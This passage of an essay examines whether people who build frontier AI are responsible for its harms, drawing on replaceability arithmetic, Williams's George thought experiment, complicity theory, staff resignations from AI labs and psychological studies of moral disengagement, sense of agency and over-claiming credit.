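3. If somebody is going to build it, a careful builder is better than a careless one.
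4. I am more careful than whoever would take my place.
5. So I may take part, and perhaps I ought to.

The first two steps offer the excuse that I do no harm because the harm would happen without me. The next two offer the justification that I do good because the work goes better with me in the job. Anyone can use the excuse, even a reckless engineer, but the justification is open only to someone who does the job differently from the person who would replace her, and people often don't show that they do. An engineer who builds a chatbot's payment page can use the excuse but would struggle to claim the justification.

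The argument is different when a company makes it, because the effect of a company closing is much harder to predict than the effect of an engineer turning down a job. A manager can call the next candidate to replace the engineer, but no single company would take Anthropic's place if it closed. Its staff, customers and investors would scatter among rivals, universities, governments and charities.

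### The arithmetic of replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a person refused to. The idea became popular among people trying to choose careers that do good. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who may save a hundred lives. If she had never trained, other surgeons would have performed many of those operations, so her true effect is smaller.

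The same subtraction works for harm. Suppose an engineer would add 2 points of progress to a lab's next model, on a scale the lab uses. If she refused the job, there is a 90% chance that the lab would hire the next candidate, who would add 1.6 points.

Net effect = her contribution − (chance of filling the post × next candidate's contribution)

That gives 2 − (0.9 × 1.6) = 2 − 1.44 = 0.56 points, or 28% of what she appears to contribute. Other assumptions give very different answers.

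| The post | Next candidate adds | Chance the lab fills it | Her net effect | Share of her 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good candidate is certain to accept | 2.0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| The example above | 1.6 | 90% | 0.56 | 28% |
| The next candidate is much weaker | 1.0 | 90% | 1.10 | 55% |
| Few people can do the job at all | 1.0 | 50% | 1.50 | 75% |

The excuse works completely only in the first row. In the second row, it removes most of her contribution, but the remaining 28% may still be a serious harm. If her work added the 8,000 expected deaths in the earlier example, 2,240 would remain.

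This sum leaves out a good deal, including any delay in finding her replacement. If the job lasts two years and the lab needs six months to find him, he adds 1.2 points instead of 1.6, and her net effect rises to 0.92.

If she takes the job, the next candidate does something else instead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple subtraction for ignoring this. One person's choice starts a chain of replacements, and each step has its own effects. Suppose the disappointed candidate goes to a rival lab and adds half a point more there than the rival would have managed without him. If she had refused, there was a 90% chance that he would have taken her post and the rival would have lost that half point. Her acceptance therefore adds another 0.45 points to the field, which brings the total to 1.01. If he becomes a maths teacher instead, her acceptance adds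 nothing more to the field. Her own alternative matters just as much, since refusing one lab to join another may achieve very little.

Progress at one lab may also speed up its rivals. If each extra point leads rivals to speed up by half a point, the original 0.56 becomes 0.84. All of these figures are invented, and some corrections could make the effect smaller, for instance if the disappointed candidate went to work for an outside evaluator. But most of the factors left out of the simple calculation make a capable engineer's effect larger.

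The justification needs a different calculation, because it depends on how dangerous the progress is as well as how much of it there is. If each point of progress from the next candidate does one unit of harm, the expected harm when the engineer refuses is 1.44 units. If she accepts, she adds 2 points, so she reduces the expected harm only if each of her points does less than 0.72 units. Her work therefore has to be more than 28% safer per point to make up for the extra progress she creates.

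People who argue that someone else would have built a technology anyway tend to discount their responsibility for its harms but not their credit for its benefits. Someone who says that another engineer would have done 72% of the damage should also accept that another engineer would have done much of the good.

In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) used replaceability as one of four arguments for taking a lucrative job and giving the money away. He considered two objections to doing this in a morally controversial industry, one about harm and one about integrity. He insisted that the argument was not only for consequentialists (people who judge acts by their results), since every moral theory should count making a difference as one consideration. Most critics could accept this modest claim, because their objection is to treating making a difference as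 the only consideration.

80,000 Hours, which had helped spread the idea, warned a year later that people were misusing it. Skilled posts often stay empty, and a person who fits a job unusually well is probably not very replaceable. Another misuse 80,000 Hours listed was ignoring the harm that one does directly.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, who described agent-regret, also invented the best-known thought experiment against this reasoning, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he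 refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal.

George's justification is better than most AI engineers can offer. If he would add 1 point of progress to the research and his keen rival would add 2, he slows it by 1 point by taking the job. A utilitarian, who wants the best total result, should therefore find it obvious that George ought to take the job, but Williams doubted that this could be the right answer.

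Williams's objection was about integrity, by which he meant something close to wholeness. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that his life is built around. Under utilitarianism, he must treat it as one preference among everybody's and give it up when the others outweigh it. He would also be as responsible for what the keen chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thought that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, and that a theory with no room for this can't explain why George's actions are his.

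The mildest consequentialist reply is that George's misery counts too, and might outweigh the good he would do by working slowly. Williams answered that George would be upset only because he thinks the work is wrong, so counting his distress as a harm does not address his objection.

A tougher reply is that if the keen chemist perfects a gas that George would have failed to perfect, the people it kills might reasonably ask why George's refusal to take part mattered more than their lives. The value of integrity also seems to depend on what a person is committed to, since a devoted weapons designer may have plenty of it.

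Consequentialists can also point out that the story assumes knowledge people hardly ever have. The older chemist knows who would get the job and how he would behave. Real people hear about the unscrupulous rival from someone who wants them to accept, at a moment when they need the money. People persuade themselves easily in these conditions, so a firm habit of refusing such work could have better results than judging each case separately. This reply allows George to refuse, but for a reason Williams would have considered irrelevant.

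George's story fits only some AI builders. A researcher who believes that AI will mostly do good doesn't give up any commitment by joining a lab. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is closer to George's position. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he says he thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined Anthropic anyway, to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Unlike George, he had other good jobs to choose from, and trying to make AI safe was already his project.

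### Taking part without making a difference

The complicity objection holds that a person can share responsibility for a wrong by joining in, even if the result would have been the same without her. Christopher Kutz used the firebombing of Dresden in 1945 to defend this view in *Complicity* (2000). Thousands of airmen took part, but hardly any of them made a noticeable difference, and many of the later crews bombed a city that was already burning. Kutz argued that each airman was still accountable for the destruction because he had intentionally done his part in a joint effort to bring it about.

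Derek Parfit once held a similar view about what people do together, but later decided that individual acts could explain everything. The legal philosopher John Gardner objected on different grounds, arguing that accomplices do make a difference through what they help others do. An airman who stayed home might have changed very little, but his squadron could not have flown if everyone had made the same choice.

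On Kutz's view, the engineer whose work helped a criminal attack a hospital is complicit in her employer's project of making and selling a good coding model, because she shared in it. She is much less clearly complicit in the attack, because she shared no project with the criminal. If the company sells its model to replace clerks, and if replacing them is wrong, she is complicit in that even though it would have happened without her. Builders are therefore most accountable, on this view, for harms their company intends or sells, and the view gives little guidance on how far they are accountable for harms the company merely failed to prevent.

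Complicity also doesn't tell us how much responsibility a small role carries. The person who orders the lab's lunches takes part in its work too, but few people would consider her as responsible as the chief scientist. Still, complicity explains a common reaction that calculating one person's effect on the outcome cannot. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, text from 2024) says that if you think the work is harmful overall, there is "a strong common-sense moral case" for not doing it yourself, even if it would get done either way.

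### Are AI builders replaceable?

80,000 Hours also doubts that this excuse holds for AI labs. Thousands of people apply, but the person hired is probably better than the runner-up, and would therefore do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent.

In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. No company pays that much for someone it can easily replace. But high pay is evidence that a researcher is hard to replace at a company, which is different from being hard to replace in the field. If Meta hires a researcher away from OpenAI, Meta gains roughly what OpenAI loses, and AI as a whole may advance at about the same pace. Part of the pay is presumably for keeping the researcher away from rivals.

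Labs also spend so much on computing that a researcher who makes a training run slightly more efficient can save a lot of money. The next candidate might do the job 98% as well, but the 2% difference could still be worth millions. High pay therefore suggests that it would matter if the best-paid researchers left the field, but it is weaker evidence about the hundreds of competent engineers who earn less.

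Believing that AI is inevitable can help make it so. If a dangerous system needs a thousand researchers and two thousand could do the work, each can correctly say that it will be built without her. If 1,500 of them stay for that reason, the system will be built, but if 1,500 leave, too few will remain to build it. Each researcher who stays also gives the others more reason to believe that the system is inevitable.

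Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told *Time* about an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people keep their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Yoshua Bengio quotes these remarks in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

The prediction that someone else would build it can be correct even if it is also self-fulfilling. Carlsmith considers the argument that labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by racing but all would do better by stopping, and that a lab should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. He replies that some competitors apparently intend to race whatever anyone else does. A careful lab's restraint cannot work as a signal to competitors who are not looking for one. The number of such competitors, and how capable they would be without help from more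 hesitant colleagues, matter more than whether AI is inevitable in the abstract.

The argument that someone else would build it anyway can also stop being true. Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up on its own bomb. People who justify their work by pointing to a competitor should check from time to time whether the competitor is still building the technology.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

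Anthropic openly makes the company version of the argument. Its constitution for its Claude models describes its position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Its earlier *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gave a more practical reason. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study them. A company at the frontier also has more influence over industry practice and regulation.

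Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive, with reservations. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that the comparison is misleading unless one also imagines what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at crippling cost to its business. He thinks no ordinary benefit of AI, such as medicine or economic growth, currently justifies the risk of developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Only the prospect that somebody else will build it could. He notes a bad version of this argument, in which someone points to the other builders but really wants to be "part of the action".

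Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, argues that this justification changes the company that relies on it. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), people who believe Anthropic is likelier than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety for that purpose. Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and now thinks it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. It also removed a commitment to pause alone under certain conditions.

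The belief also gives Anthropic a motive to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the weaker its reason for racing them. Zarkesh worries that this makes it harder for the labs to agree to slow down. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a good deal of credit for its safety research, its work on regulation and its decision to move a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. The letter is one former employee's reading of the company's motives, but any lab that justified itself this way would have the same incentive, however sincere its people were.

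Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also remarks that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". How much a careful lab helps depends on how hard the problem turns out to be. It helps a great deal if safety mainly requires competence and conscientiousness, but it may fail only slightly later than a careless lab if safety requires a scientific breakthrough that nobody is close to. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely, but is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

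### Should safety staff leave?

Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, addressed his letter of 8 October 2026 to the researchers he had trained and to those who had trained on his work. He told them that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He said he was not judging people who stay in the labs, and accepted that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he rejected the argument that America must get there before China, and each company's claim that only it would deploy the technology morally, because he thought neither country and none of the companies were prepared to build AI safely. He wrote that safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

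Bengio also has somewhere for these people to go. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore competing with their employers for staff, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Offering them other work also addresses one weakness of the usual advice to quit, since resigning does much less good if the person has nothing useful to do next.

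In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety colleagues who feel trapped by the replaceability argument. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, but if they carry on, they may be taking part in enormous harm. Benton left for a job at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies from outside.

A more radical argument holds that safety researchers do harm just by working at AGI labs. Remmelt Ellen gives four reasons in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). Safety methods cannot catch up with systems that other engineers keep making more complex. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn those models into products. Managers under competitive pressure can reassign safety researchers to work they never signed up for. A safety team that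 looks serious helps a lab recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

Some evidence supports the second and fourth of these, the overlap with products and the help with recruiting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, began as a safety technique, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it has arguably sped up the whole field. Fortune (2024) reported that a reputation for safety was helping companies attract staff, and that Anthropic had benefited most. Neither fact shows that the harm exceeds the good. A method that makes models both safer and more useful might be worth having even if some time is lost.

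One reader answered Ellen with the replaceability argument. If a safety-minded researcher turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the lab will still advertise its safety team. The reader added that organisations come to believe what their members keep saying, so a lab without worried people will end up less worried. On this view, even a capabilities job can be worth taking, because managers find it harder to dismiss alarm from an engineer than from a safety specialist, whose job is to raise it.

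Another person asked Ellen why these jobs would be better left to people outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Ellen answered that it is too narrow to consider only one person's decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that something was wrong. Ellen would also rather have less talented people join the labs. This position is consistent, because if a team's work does net harm, it is better for weaker researchers to do it. In that case, the reader's point that the replacement would be worse supports Ellen's view. Ellen and the reader disagree about whether the work does good, and estimating how replaceable a researcher is can't settle that.

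80,000 Hours also replied. It disagreed that safety research at the labs does net harm, and said that for some people a lab could be the best career step even in a role outside safety. Its longer advice is more cautious, calling "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate" progress a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions. It also warns that colleagues may gradually talk a newcomer out of her worries and that high pay can keep people in jobs they think they should leave. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an online post about whether to work at a frontier lab, advises against it in every case, arguing that the main product of every lab is faster progress towards machines that nobody can yet align.

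Carlsmith replies to this last argument that a person should expect to strengthen whatever her employer is doing, unless she has a specific reason to think her own work has the opposite effect. Safety staff can sometimes give such a reason, and he thinks he can. But he grants that whether it is permissible to work for a harmful institution, even when doing so has good results, is a separate question. He also promises to leave if he concludes that he was wrong, and to manage his finances so that he can.

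### How to tell whether someone is replaceable

The most direct test is to ask the employer, as 80,000 Hours suggests, what it would do if it could not hire you. A hiring manager has reasons to flatter you, so specific details are more useful than praise. These include how many people reached the final round, how closely matched they were, how long the last vacancy stayed open, and whether the company would hire the runner-up or cancel the project.

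For someone already in the job, past departures are better evidence of how replaceable they are. If a comparable colleague left last year and the team still delivered the same model in the same month, its members are probably quite replaceable, but not if the work stopped for half a year. Long absences for illness or parental leave can provide similar evidence, although colleagues may be taking on extra work that they would not keep doing if the person weren't coming back.

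A researcher can also look at how soon others arrived at her best ideas. If two other groups published the same method within three months, the field would have had it almost as soon without her. If nobody came near it for years, she made a large difference and cannot use the excuse for that work. This is harder to judge at frontier labs, where a rival may have found the same method and kept it secret.

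Economists estimate how much total employment in a whole occupation rises when one more person becomes willing to do the job. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, calls this the "elasticity" of labour. Newcomers mostly displace other people if employment hardly rises, and mostly add to the work that gets done if it rises by nearly one. An estimate for software engineers in general would be of little use for understanding the few people who can design a large training run.

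None of this evidence supports the justification, because it doesn't show that she acts differently from her likely successor. A tester could list the times she delayed a release, reported a result that others wanted to leave out, or persuaded a manager to change a plan, and then ask honestly which of these the runner-up for her job would also have done. An engineer who has been at a lab for three years and cannot name one such occasion has good reason to doubt that she is the careful builder in the argument.

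## Why people feel less or more responsible than they are

An engineer who asks whether she is more careful than her likely successor has to rely partly on her own sense of what she has done, and that sense can be wrong in either direction. People tend to feel less responsible when someone orders them to act, when a colleague could have acted instead, or when the harm happens far away. They tend to feel more responsible when they remember their own work better than everyone else's, or when they believe that preventing a disaster depends on them. Psychologists have tested most of these effects, though usually on students and rarely on people who build AI.

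### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura coined the term moral disengagement for the ways of thinking that let people take part in harm without blaming themselves. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) argues that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them. A person can therefore break standards she still holds without feeling guilty if she thinks about the act in a way that stops her from applying them. He describes eight such ways of thinking. The examples in the table are invented.

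| Mechanism | How it works | An engineering example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy purpose | "We can't wait for the safety tests, because this model will help cure diseases." |
| Euphemistic labelling | A mild name hides the harm | A team logs the model's instructions for making a poison as "over-helpfulness". |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the act look good | "We skipped half the tests, but our rival doesn't test at all." |
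| Displacement of responsibility | An authority answers for the act | "The vice-president signed the release form." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people took part that nobody feels answerable | "Four hundred people worked on this model." |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | The person avoids or disbelieves evidence of harm | A developer stops reading users' complaints. |
| Blaming the victim | The injured party brought it on themselves | "The hospital should have updated its server." |
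| Dehumanisation | The victims stop seeming like people | A product team calls the clerks its model will replace "headcount". |

Bandura took most of his examples from war, terrorism and politics, which have little in common with an engineer skipping a test. But some of what he says about organisations applies to any large employer. When people divide up a task, each part looks harmless, and they concentrate on the details of their own job. Superiors also deliberately avoid finding things out. Bandura quotes a Secretary of State who told a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." An executive who is content with a one-page summary of the security tests may be doing something similar.

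People can be morally disengaged and still work hard. Bandura points out that people who disowned all responsibility would be unreliable staff, because they would work only when told to. An organisation that does harm gets the best service from people who take their duties to their superiors very seriously and feel nothing about the results. An engineer can meet every deadline and write immaculate code without thinking about what the code is for.

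Some of the thoughts in the table may also be true. Perhaps the hospital should have updated its server, and the vice-president did sign the form. Bandura's list explains how a thought can relieve guilt, but naming the mechanism doesn't show that the thought is wrong. As a rough check, the engineer can ask whether they would accept the same excuse from someone at a rival lab.

### Orders and the presence of other people

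People have an obvious motive to say they were only obeying orders. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested whether orders also change how an action feels at the time. They measured the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world.

In their first experiment, pairs of women who were strangers took turns as agent and victim. On each of 60 trials, the agent could press one key to earn 5p by harming the victim, or another to do no harm. In one group the victim lost 5p, and in the other she received a painful electric shock. The agent first chose freely, and then an experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press each time. Every press set off a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay. People usually judge the delay to be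 shorter when they act voluntarily than when someone else moves their finger, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

The women's estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 under orders. This is a large effect (partial eta squared = 0.31, meaning that the orders accounted for about 31% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained). In a second experiment with 20 women, the averages were 366 and 425 milliseconds (partial eta squared = 0.49). These women also rated how responsible they had felt, averaging 87% when they chose freely, 35% under orders, and 18% when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key. The first two ratings differed by 2.19 standard deviations, where psychologists usually count 0.8 as large. The brain's response to the tone was also weaker under orders. None of these results depended on whether a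 particular press did any harm.

The estimates of delay are harder to interpret than the ratings. In the first experiment the free choices always came before the orders, so boredom may have contributed to the difference. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) found that people perceived similarly shortened delays when they only watched a virtual hand press a button. This suggests that the measure may reflect a belief about cause and effect more than a sense of agency.

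The experiment also can't show that people under orders feel less responsible than they are. Someone who obeys an order is often less responsible than someone who chose freely, and nobody knows whether 35% is too low, too high or about right. Caspar and colleagues draw the cautious legal conclusion that obedient people may really experience less agency, but society can still expect them to resist doing evil.

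In *Only giving orders?*, a follow-up, participants gave the orders instead of the experimenter. Obeying orders again reduced participants' sense of agency, and those who gave orders felt less agency than when they acted for themselves. Perhaps, then, neither the person who decides nor the person who acts in a hierarchy feels fully like the author of the result. Executives, for example, order a training run but leave the code to engineers, who did not make that decision.

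The feeling can weaken even without orders. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, asked people to stop a rolling marble before it crashed, either alone or with a co-player who could also stop it. When the other player could have acted, participants felt less control over the outcome, even though it was always obvious who had stopped the marble. A brain signal associated with monitoring results was also weaker.

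Participants could still have been shifting blame, but a second experiment made that less likely. *Losing Control in Social Situations* reports that the other player's presence reduced participants' sense of agency by about the same amount however many points they had lost. People who wanted to blame a partner would presumably do so most after their biggest losses.

People claim more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, but the gap is apparently no larger when they act with others than when they act alone. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, the standardised difference among 40 participants was 0.82 when they acted alone, 0.61 in pairs and 0.77 in groups. A tester who knows that three colleagues could also raise the alarm may therefore feel less responsible for staying silent than she would on her own, without making excuses. The stakes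 in these experiments were a few points or pence, though, and it is unclear how well the effects hold when a decision takes months and people could die.

### The weapons designers at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who found many weapons designers at ease with their work, had been an anti-nuclear activist. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 after he debated and was impressed by a scientist from the nuclear weapons laboratory there. He had no security clearance, so he shared houses with employees, went to their churches, played in the laboratory's baseball and basketball leagues, and interviewed dozens of designers about their lives.

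In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a public talk, Gusterson describes asking nuclear weapons designers whether they had thought about the ethics of their job. They kept telling him he was lucky to have found them, because "my colleagues don't think about it like I do." If they were all telling the truth, they were all wrong about their colleagues. Gusterson concluded that the designers did think about ethics but that the laboratory gave them no place to do it together. In a passage from his book *Nuclear Rites*, quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, an administrator who had quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement gives his impression that most employees had never thought much about the morality of their work. But he was also guessing about his colleagues, as the designers had been.

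The designers felt at ease mainly because they did not expect anyone to use the weapons. They thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, and one was proud of saving millions of lives by preventing a third world war. In an interview with the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson recalled a scientist who thought it immoral to work on conventional weapons such as napalm, because armies actually use them. Gusterson also said that designers at the laboratory called a bomb a "device" and described its victims as "carbonized" rather than burned to death.

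The comparison with napalm and the mild words fit Bandura's account. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of *Nuclear Rites*, reports that most of the scientists mentioned the bombs' effects on people only in passing. Three of them had watched explosions above ground. One called the result impressive and interesting. Another found it stunning but had a heavy feeling that turned into lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, wet himself, and eventually gave up weapons work. By the 1980s the tests took place underground, and designers saw only needles flickering on instruments.

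This is good evidence that distance and habit can keep people from having feelings about harm, but it doesn't show that the designers were wrong. If nuclear deterrence prevented a world war, they were entitled to feel untroubled. The reviewer thought the designers were wrong, and complained that Gusterson had confused respecting people's stories with declining to judge them. But his restraint is useful for understanding how people come to feel as they do. He describes a community in which a decent, often liberal and churchgoing person could spend a career designing hydrogen bombs without much distress, and he doesn't assume that such people must be hiding something.

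### How modular software moves responsibility elsewhere

Programmers have built large systems out of separate parts, or modules, since the 1970s. A programmer needs to know what a module does but not how it works inside. This is good engineering, because nobody could keep track of every detail of an operating system. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) argue that working this way also teaches developers to treat the effects of their work as somebody else's responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects, all before the release of ChatGPT.

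Almost all of them acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the chain. One developer of general-purpose tools compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. He said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled a machine translation demo from parts other people had written. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because he had not built it, and he took none for biased translations because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

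Even people at the end of the chain, who can see the customers, may not accept responsibility. The technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality training for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him ignore some of the social side of the work. He also worried about those before him in the chain, since his product ran on Facebook's headsets and he did not trust Facebook.

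Widder and Nafus noticed that their interviewees often described their own choices in the passive voice, saying, for example, that the data "was taken" from official sources. Bandura lists this habit among the ways people make an act seem as if no one did it. But the engineer with the translation demonstration wasn't being evasive. He began the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be useful for research on ethics.

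Outside the role of engineer, the same people could see a connection between their work and its effects. When friends asked one of them whether he was getting people killed with drones, he could not honestly deny it. A woman who looked through a client's training videos saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client went away. She had seen the people her work would affect, which most of her colleagues probably had not.

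Later studies of AI supply chains describe the same pattern between organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find the point of failure or the party who could fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that responsibility is diluted in the same way among teams and levels of management inside a single company. This finding is more relevant to frontier labs, which do much more of the work themselves than the firms in the interviews did. People at a lab can't tell themselves that some unknown customer will train the model properly, but the pre-training team can still leave bias for the fine-tuning team to fix, and both can leave misuse to the people who write the usage policy.

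### When AI writes the code

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One engineer had written no code for five months. Each engineer was contributing about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

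Huxiu's *AI 同事”，把人干抑郁了* (2026), a Chinese article about working with AI colleagues, relays one Anthropic employee's account. On days when everything works, this person feels that nothing they do matters, because the machines will always do it better and faster. On days when everything breaks, they have no idea why and realise they no longer know what they are doing. The article also reports that engineers at the company had become lonely because each now worked mainly with AI agents, and that a manager had begun organising pair-programming lunches.

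People usually feel responsible when they believe their actions matter and understand what they are doing, and the employee describes losing both that belief and that understanding. But an engineer may feel less like the product's author while having more effect on it than before. If she approves eight times as much code in the same number of hours, she has an eighth of the time to read each line, and a careless approval can let through more mistakes than it used to.

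In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people across four studies imagined a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either a human or an AI system. Nothing in the story indicated who was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

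In studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants consistently gave the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 points in the first study (48 against 41, or 0.24 standard deviations) to 14 points in one condition of the second (0.71 standard deviations). It appeared whether participants were judging themselves or someone else, and whether the mistake was falsified financial data or a wrong file number. The main explanation the researchers found was that people thought the AI had less freedom to decide, which accounted for roughly 44% of the effect in the study that measured it. Whether the AI seemed to have a mind made no detectable difference.

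The first-person results are less dramatic than they first appear. With a human partner, participants assigned themselves between 41 and 48 points, slightly less than half. With an AI partner, they assigned themselves between 48 and 59. So working with an AI mostly removed people's slight tendency to take less than half the blame when they share it with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as correct, but a person who can overrule a machine arguably should answer for more than half of what they do together.

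The loans were imagined, and none of the studies involved programmers or an AI that works unsupervised for hours. The studies also measured people's considered judgments about who is responsible, while the marble experiment measured how much control people felt. One can rise while the other falls. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that a robot's presence can lower a person's sense of agency much as another human's does. An engineer who approves Claude's code might therefore feel that she hardly did anything and still believe, as everyone else does, that she is responsible for it.

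### Claiming more than one's share

Memory is probably the most common reason people feel too responsible. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples to mark on a line how responsible each spouse was for 20 activities, such as making breakfast and cleaning the house. If the spouses had agreed, their shares would have added up to 100%, but the average total was higher for 16 of the 20 activities. The couples also over-claimed responsibility for unflattering things, such as causing arguments, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation. Ross and Sicoly found that people recalled more examples of their own contributions than of their spouse's, and that those with a greater imbalance tended to over-claim more.

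Over-claiming gets worse in larger groups. Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley, in *Many Hands Make Overlooked Work* (2016), studied academics who had written articles together and business students who worked in study groups. The larger the group, the further the total of its members' claimed shares of the work exceeded 100%, and two experiments that varied group size gave the same result. Over-claiming fell when people first had to consider what each of the others had done.

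A simple model shows why size matters. Suppose everyone on a team does the same amount of work, but each person notices only half of what each of the others does. In a team of *n* people, each then claims

1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1)/2) = 2 ÷ (n + 1)

In a pair, each person claims 67% instead of 50%, for a total of 133%. In a team of 20, each claims 9.5% instead of 5%, for a total of 190%. In a team of 400, each claims about 0.5% instead of 0.25%, for a total of almost 200%.

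The model also reconciles these findings with the experiments on the presence of others. As a team grows, each member feels less responsible, but the feeling doesn't shrink as fast as the member's real share. And it shows how little over-claiming can explain. An engineer on a team of 400 who doubles her share still claims only half of one per cent, which is hardly enough to keep her awake. (Claims above 100% are an error only if the question is about dividing up a total. As the example of the three labs showed, several people can each be able to prevent the whole of a harm.)

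### The illusion of control

Someone who feels responsible for an entire outcome is more likely to be overestimating her control of it. Ellen Langer named this tendency in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In her best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one the seller gave them. Before the draw, the seller asked how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had been handed a ticket wanted $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen one wanted $8.67, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer argued that people feel in control of a chance event when it has features that normally go with skill, such as choice, competition or practice.

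The lottery result has a simpler explanation, though. Langer recorded the price people asked for their tickets, and they may have asked more for a ticket they had picked because they would have felt foolish if they sold it and it won. They could have felt this way without believing that their choice improved the odds.

Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore raised a more general objection in *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control* (2011). Most earlier experiments on the illusion of control put people in situations where they had no control, so they could only err by overestimating it. When Gino and colleagues varied how much control people had, those with little overestimated it and those with a lot underestimated it. People seem to judge their control poorly, tending to guess towards the middle.

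If this laboratory result holds for AI companies, junior engineers will tend to overestimate their control and chief executives will tend to underestimate theirs. That would be consistent with leaders saying they cannot slow down alone, though they also have strong commercial reasons to say so. The result also comes from a task with a few buttons, which is very different from running a company.

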